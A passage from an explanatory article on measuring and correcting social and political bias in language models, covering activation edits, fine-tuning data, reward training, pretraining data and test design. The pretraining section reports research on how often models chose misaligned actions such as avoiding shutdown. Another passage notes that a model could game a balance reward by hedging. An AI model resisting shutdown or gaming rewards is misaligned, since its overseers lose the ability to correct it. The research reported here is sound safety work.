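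Hiding names doesn't solve the problem either, because models also reacted to details such as membership of an alumni group at Morehouse, a historically Black college. In another hiring study, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), neither of two anti-bias prompts consistently reduced the bias.

Prompts may work better for correcting political tone. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral. But even a successful instruction doesn't change the model's weights, just as OpenAI's instruction to Codex about goblins didn't.

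Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the model's activations while it ran. They found a direction u that separates, for example, Black from white candidates, and calculated the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along it. They then moved every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v + (b − v · u) × u

If the averages are 1 and 3, every activation ends up at 2 in that direction, so the later layers can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. After this edit, the gaps in interview rates were typically below 1% and always below 2.5%. Scores on MMLU fell by less than 0.5% for two models and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma 3 models. The edit requires access to the weights. It also works only for biases that depend on recognizing a group, so it wouldn't help with a tendency to support free childcare.

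### Fine-tuning data

An older experiment shows that removing one source of a bias may not reduce it. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) studied RoBERTa, an early language model that developers fine-tuned for one task at a time. One task was to identify a person's occupation from an online biography. The fine-tuned model recognized surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography used "he" as when it used "she". The team tried subtracting gender associations from the pretrained model's word representations before fine-tuning, but the ratio stayed about the same however strongly they applied this correction.

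The fine-tuning data predicted the bias better. Where the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of correct answers for women to those for men was 6.5% higher. But balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies hardly changed the result. The counts were only a rough measure of what the model learned from the data, since balancing them doesn't change how the biographies describe men and women.

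The second task was to detect toxic comments, and the models wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned groups such as gay people. Steed and colleagues deleted every comment mentioning these groups from the fine-tuning data, but the pattern of errors stayed almost the same (a correlation of 0.93). When they fine-tuned a model with random weights and kept the comments, a similar pattern appeared (0.64). It disappeared only when they both used random weights and deleted the comments (0.09).

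Either source alone was therefore enough to produce much of the bias. A developer who removes only one such source will see little change, and may wrongly conclude that it played no part. However, the model with random weights was also much less accurate (67% against 94%), so removing pretraining did not affect only the bias.

Filtering can work when the harmful examples are mostly in the fine-tuning data, as in the Concept Influence experiments. Developers can also keep the examples and limit what the model learns from them. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues do this with persona vectors, which are trait directions like those in Concept Influence. In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose the data push the model toward a trait level of 10 and the vector supplies 7. The weights then need to learn only the remaining 3,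 so the model should show a level of about 3 once the vector is removed.

The real effect is less complete. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that raised sycophancy or hallucination to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest steering, the trait levels were:

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
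| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

MMLU scores moved by no more than 2.1 points as the steering increased, but steering against hallucination also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. On one safety test, compliance fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in the smaller Qwen model. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and in Llama it raised compliance on the same test from 8.2% to 11.9%. These are single runs, so the smaller changes could be noise.

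### Rewards and guidelines

Ordinary preference training may leave a bias nearly untouched. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, measured covert racial bias using tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in Standard American English. They asked how likely the model was to describe each writer with a given trait, such as "lazy" or "brilliant". The score is the average of

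ln [P(trait | African American English) / P(trait | Standard American English)]

A score of 0 means the dialect makes no difference. Llama 3 8B associated very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. This pattern remained after three methods of preference training.

With DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the scores rose by an average of 0.175, which multiplies the probability ratio by about 1.19. When supervised fine-tuning came first, they rose by an average of only 0.053, a factor of 1.05. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that the earlier fine-tuning made the bias harder to change. In both cases, the scores for different traits moved by similar amounts (standard deviations of 0.031 and 0.005), so even the larger shift did little to change which traits the model associated most with each dialect.

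The preference data weren't about dialect, so this result shows the limits of general preference training, not of every possible reward. The team also used low-rank adaptation, which may have limited the change. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more post-training, varied less in its associations across traits, but it associated nearly all of them with Standard American English.

A reward that directly targets the bias can work much better. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat matching political requests alike. GPT-5.5, for example, wrote a strong critique of Christianity on request, but refused to attack Islam in the same way and offered a more qualified critique. The team trained Qwen3 14B with reinforcement learning on roughly 1,000 prompts. For half of them, a judge model compared each answer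 with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and gave the highest score to answers midway between the two.

A model could get that score by hedging on everything, so the team multiplied it by a score for helpfulness. An evasive answer then earned little or nothing, however balanced it was. On the other half of the prompts, the team rewarded helpfulness alone. On a scale where 100% means no detected difference in framing, the model's score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness on political requests rose from 51.6% to 95.1%.

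This is good evidence that post-training can correct a political bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge during training and GPT-5.5 during testing, so the model hadn't merely learned one judge's preferences. The trained model also valued the lives of people of different races, religions and political views more equally, although the training didn't target this. But both judges used the same list of 38 manipulation techniques, so the main test can't detect a slant that the list doesn't cover.

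The different results fit the earlier finding by Bhatia and colleagues that preference training changes a model's stances when the paired answers differ in values. Smaller studies also support targeted rewards. *BiasGRPO* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a reward for less biased answers reduced social bias in Microsoft's Phi-2 more than DPO or PPO did, without lowering its truthfulness score.

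Developers can also build the correction into the reward model. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add a penalty when the reward model's predictions differ between groups:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (gap between groups − allowed gap)

During training, λ rises while the gap is too large. Annotators or a classifier must label each example with the group it concerns. The method's guarantee is weakest for small groups, because one part of the possible error is inversely proportional to the square root of the smallest group's size. Halving that part requires four times as many examples from that group.

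Rewriting the annotation guideline takes less work, but it affects the model only through the preference pairs that annotators then produce. Correcting the bias this way may take many pairs, since offsetting the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma took about 100,000.

### Pretraining data

The largest effects from changing pretraining data concern how models expect an AI to behave, rather than social or political bias. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on different text about AI. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it, and counted how often it chose the misaligned one:

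| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |
| About 1% added documents on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing 9.3% of the documents. Finding the text responsible for a bias may therefore matter less than supplying enough text that teaches the alternative. After the same SFT and DPO, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

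Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, so Tice and colleagues couldn't repeat runs with other random seeds. Still, a difference of 25 points or more is unlikely to be due to the choice of seed. The added documents lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Adding the documents only in a short extra training stage at the end required about a tenth as much synthetic text. The resulting assistant chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. A developer could therefore try such a correction on an existing base model before training a new one.

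For social bias, the evidence is weaker, because the data recipes that Yahia and colleagues compared had few consistent effects.

### Whether to correct early or late

Yahia and colleagues argue for correcting bias in pretraining, but Steed and colleagues found early corrections mostly futile. The disagreement is partly about the effect of later training. RoBERTa learned the same bias again from its fine-tuning data, whereas ordinary post-training left most of Olmo 2's stereotypes in place. Steed and colleagues also edited a trained model rather than its pretraining text.

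Removing bad text early can even make a later correction harder. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small Olmo models on C4 with varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive posts. They then scored the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100:

| Share of 4chan text | Base model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
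| 0% | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 10% | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 |

The 4chan text made the base model more toxic but the DPO model much less toxic. Li and colleagues' explanation is that seeing more toxic text gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, so later training can suppress toxicity with less effect on everything else. The benefit has a limit, since toxicity after DPO was higher with 20% 4chan text than with 15%. Nobody has shown that the same holds for political or national bias.

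Timing within pretraining matters too. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful passages to explain the danger and added examples of refusals. They introduced this material at the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. Until then, the models trained only on safe text. With ordinary sampling, the base models that received the material after 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that never received it was the least safe. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, introducing it at the start or after 20% worked better. Introducing it at the start was also best for a method that steers away from answers the model itself flags as unsafe.

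A late correction can wear off if training continues. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers. The comparison favours the documents because they contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers. After 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, the documents' advantage had disappeared.

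The correction by Tice and colleagues survived more than two million post-training conversations. They used at least 500 million tokens of synthetic text, about 100 times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh, which probably explains part of the difference.

The best place for a correction therefore depends on where the bias arose and what later training does to it:

| Origin | Effect of later training | Example | Where to correct |
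|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly preserves it | Stereotypes in Olmo 2 | Pretraining, or post-training aimed at the bias |
| Pretraining | Overwrites it | Stances on immigration | The post-training data that set the final stance |
| Post-training | Little or none follows | Qwen's preference for China | Post-training |
| Either stage alone is enough | Teaches it again | RoBERTa's toxicity errors | Both stages |

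### A test protocol

Before making the correction, the developer should write down the tests and the result that would count as success. They should then compare the corrected model with a control that had the same amount of training without the correction. A thorough test has seven parts:

1. **Use the original measure and a different one.** A single benchmark can exaggerate a success, as the stereotype scores under the strictest FineWeb-Edu filter showed.
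2. **Report each category separately.** *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models favoured stereotypes about gender and profession but opposed those about race and religion. Their average bias was close to zero because the two cancelled out.
3. **Write prompts unlike those used in the correction.** They should include realistic detail and other languages. Across 11 models and 16 languages, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, found that the language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the variation in what models wrote as neutral text as the choice of model did.
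4. **Test overt and covert forms.** An overt test names the group, while a covert one uses a cue such as dialect or a college. The two can disagree completely. Barnhart and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 Vision associated extreme traits with African American English in text, but with white people when it saw photographs.
5. **Check general ability and refusals.** Knowledge scores alone would have missed the side effects of preventative steering.
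6. **Repeat the correction with several seeds.** Yahia and colleagues found that the seeds with the least bias on one benchmark were not the best on another, so picking a lucky seed is not a reliable correction.
7. **Test again after every later stage and in the next model.** A balance reached after SFT may not last, since the tilt toward female characters that Gadhia and colleagues measured in Olmo 3 seemed to keep growing in later stages. The goblin habit also reappeared in GPT-5.5.

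### Judging a drop of 3 points

Suppose a developer changes a pretraining filter, trains a new model, and sees its CrowS-Pairs score fall from 60% to 57%. Across the ten Pythia seeds that Yahia and colleagues compared, the overall score had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. If the developer's models vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of

√2 × 1.21 ≈ 1.71 points

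The drop is 1.75 times that. A filter with no effect would produce a change at least this large, in either direction, about 8% of the time, or closer to 11% once we account for having estimated the spread from only ten runs. One run of each version therefore gives suggestive but not convincing evidence.

With n runs of each version, the standard error falls to 1.21 × √(2/n). If the average drop remains 3 points, and we treat the spread as known, the results are:

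| Runs of each version | Standard error | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | −0.4 to 6.4 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1.1 to 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 1.5 to 4.5 |

Three runs of each version would be enough to show that the filter lowers the overall score, but they would give little information about physical appearance, where the standard deviation was 5.9 points. Matching the overall score's precision there would take about 70 runs of each version.

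The developer also has to count failed attempts. If they try ten useless filters, each with its own control run, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will seem to lower the score by 3 points or more. Rerunning the filter that seemed to work with new seeds guards against being misled by such a chance result.

The developer must also measure the spread by repeating the stage that changed. If both versions start from the same base model and differ only in SFT, the developer should repeat the SFT, because the spread between pretraining seeds is irrelevant. The spread between SFT runs can be large, as it was for status-quo bias in the retrained OLMo models.

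### What counts as corrected

Even a real fall from 60% to 57% covers only 30% of the distance to an even split, and someone has to decide whether an even split is the goal. In the invented audit of the childcare question, the assistant agreed 80% of the time, compared with 62% of adults in a survey. Matching the survey means lowering the assistant's log-odds of agreeing by 0.90, and reaching an even split means lowering them by 1.39. A third possible target is for the assistant to give no opinion, in which case any agreement is a failure.

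OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets a target close to the third. It defines five kinds of political bias, including stating personal political opinions, covering one side more fully and refusing political questions without good reason. A grading model scores answers to about 500 prompts from 0 to 1, where lower is better. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so a developer using this test should aim for their score rather than zero.

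OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. Phan and colleagues scored the later GPT-5.5 at only 38% for consistent framing. The figures are compatible because most ordinary conversations aren't political, while Phan and colleagues asked for one-sided arguments on divisive subjects. A company could therefore call its model corrected by one measure even though it is badly biased by the other.

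Graders can also apply the same standard differently. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. A correction can also improve one fairness measure without improving another. On a set of employment data, Choi and colleagues reduced the gap in average predictions between groups from 0.037 to 0.007, but the gap in accuracy stayed at about 0.11.

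Some targets come from outside the company. A July 2025 US executive order aimed to keep "woke" AI out of government, though Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it was unclear how companies could comply. Hall suggests using the public's perception of slant, so the result depends on whom the developer asks.

Once a developer trains a model toward a target such as political balance, that target is a human instruction too and needs its own entry in the inventory. For the Qwen model that Phan and colleagues trained, the entry would include the list of 38 techniques, both judges' prompts and versions, and the left- and right-leaning example answers, which Gemini wrote. It would also include the list of paired topics, because someone decided that Obama is the counterpart of Reagan and socialism the counterpart of capitalism. If the developer recorded only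 "reduced political bias", a later investigator who found the model treating two such topics alike couldn't tell whether it learned this from the web or from the correction.
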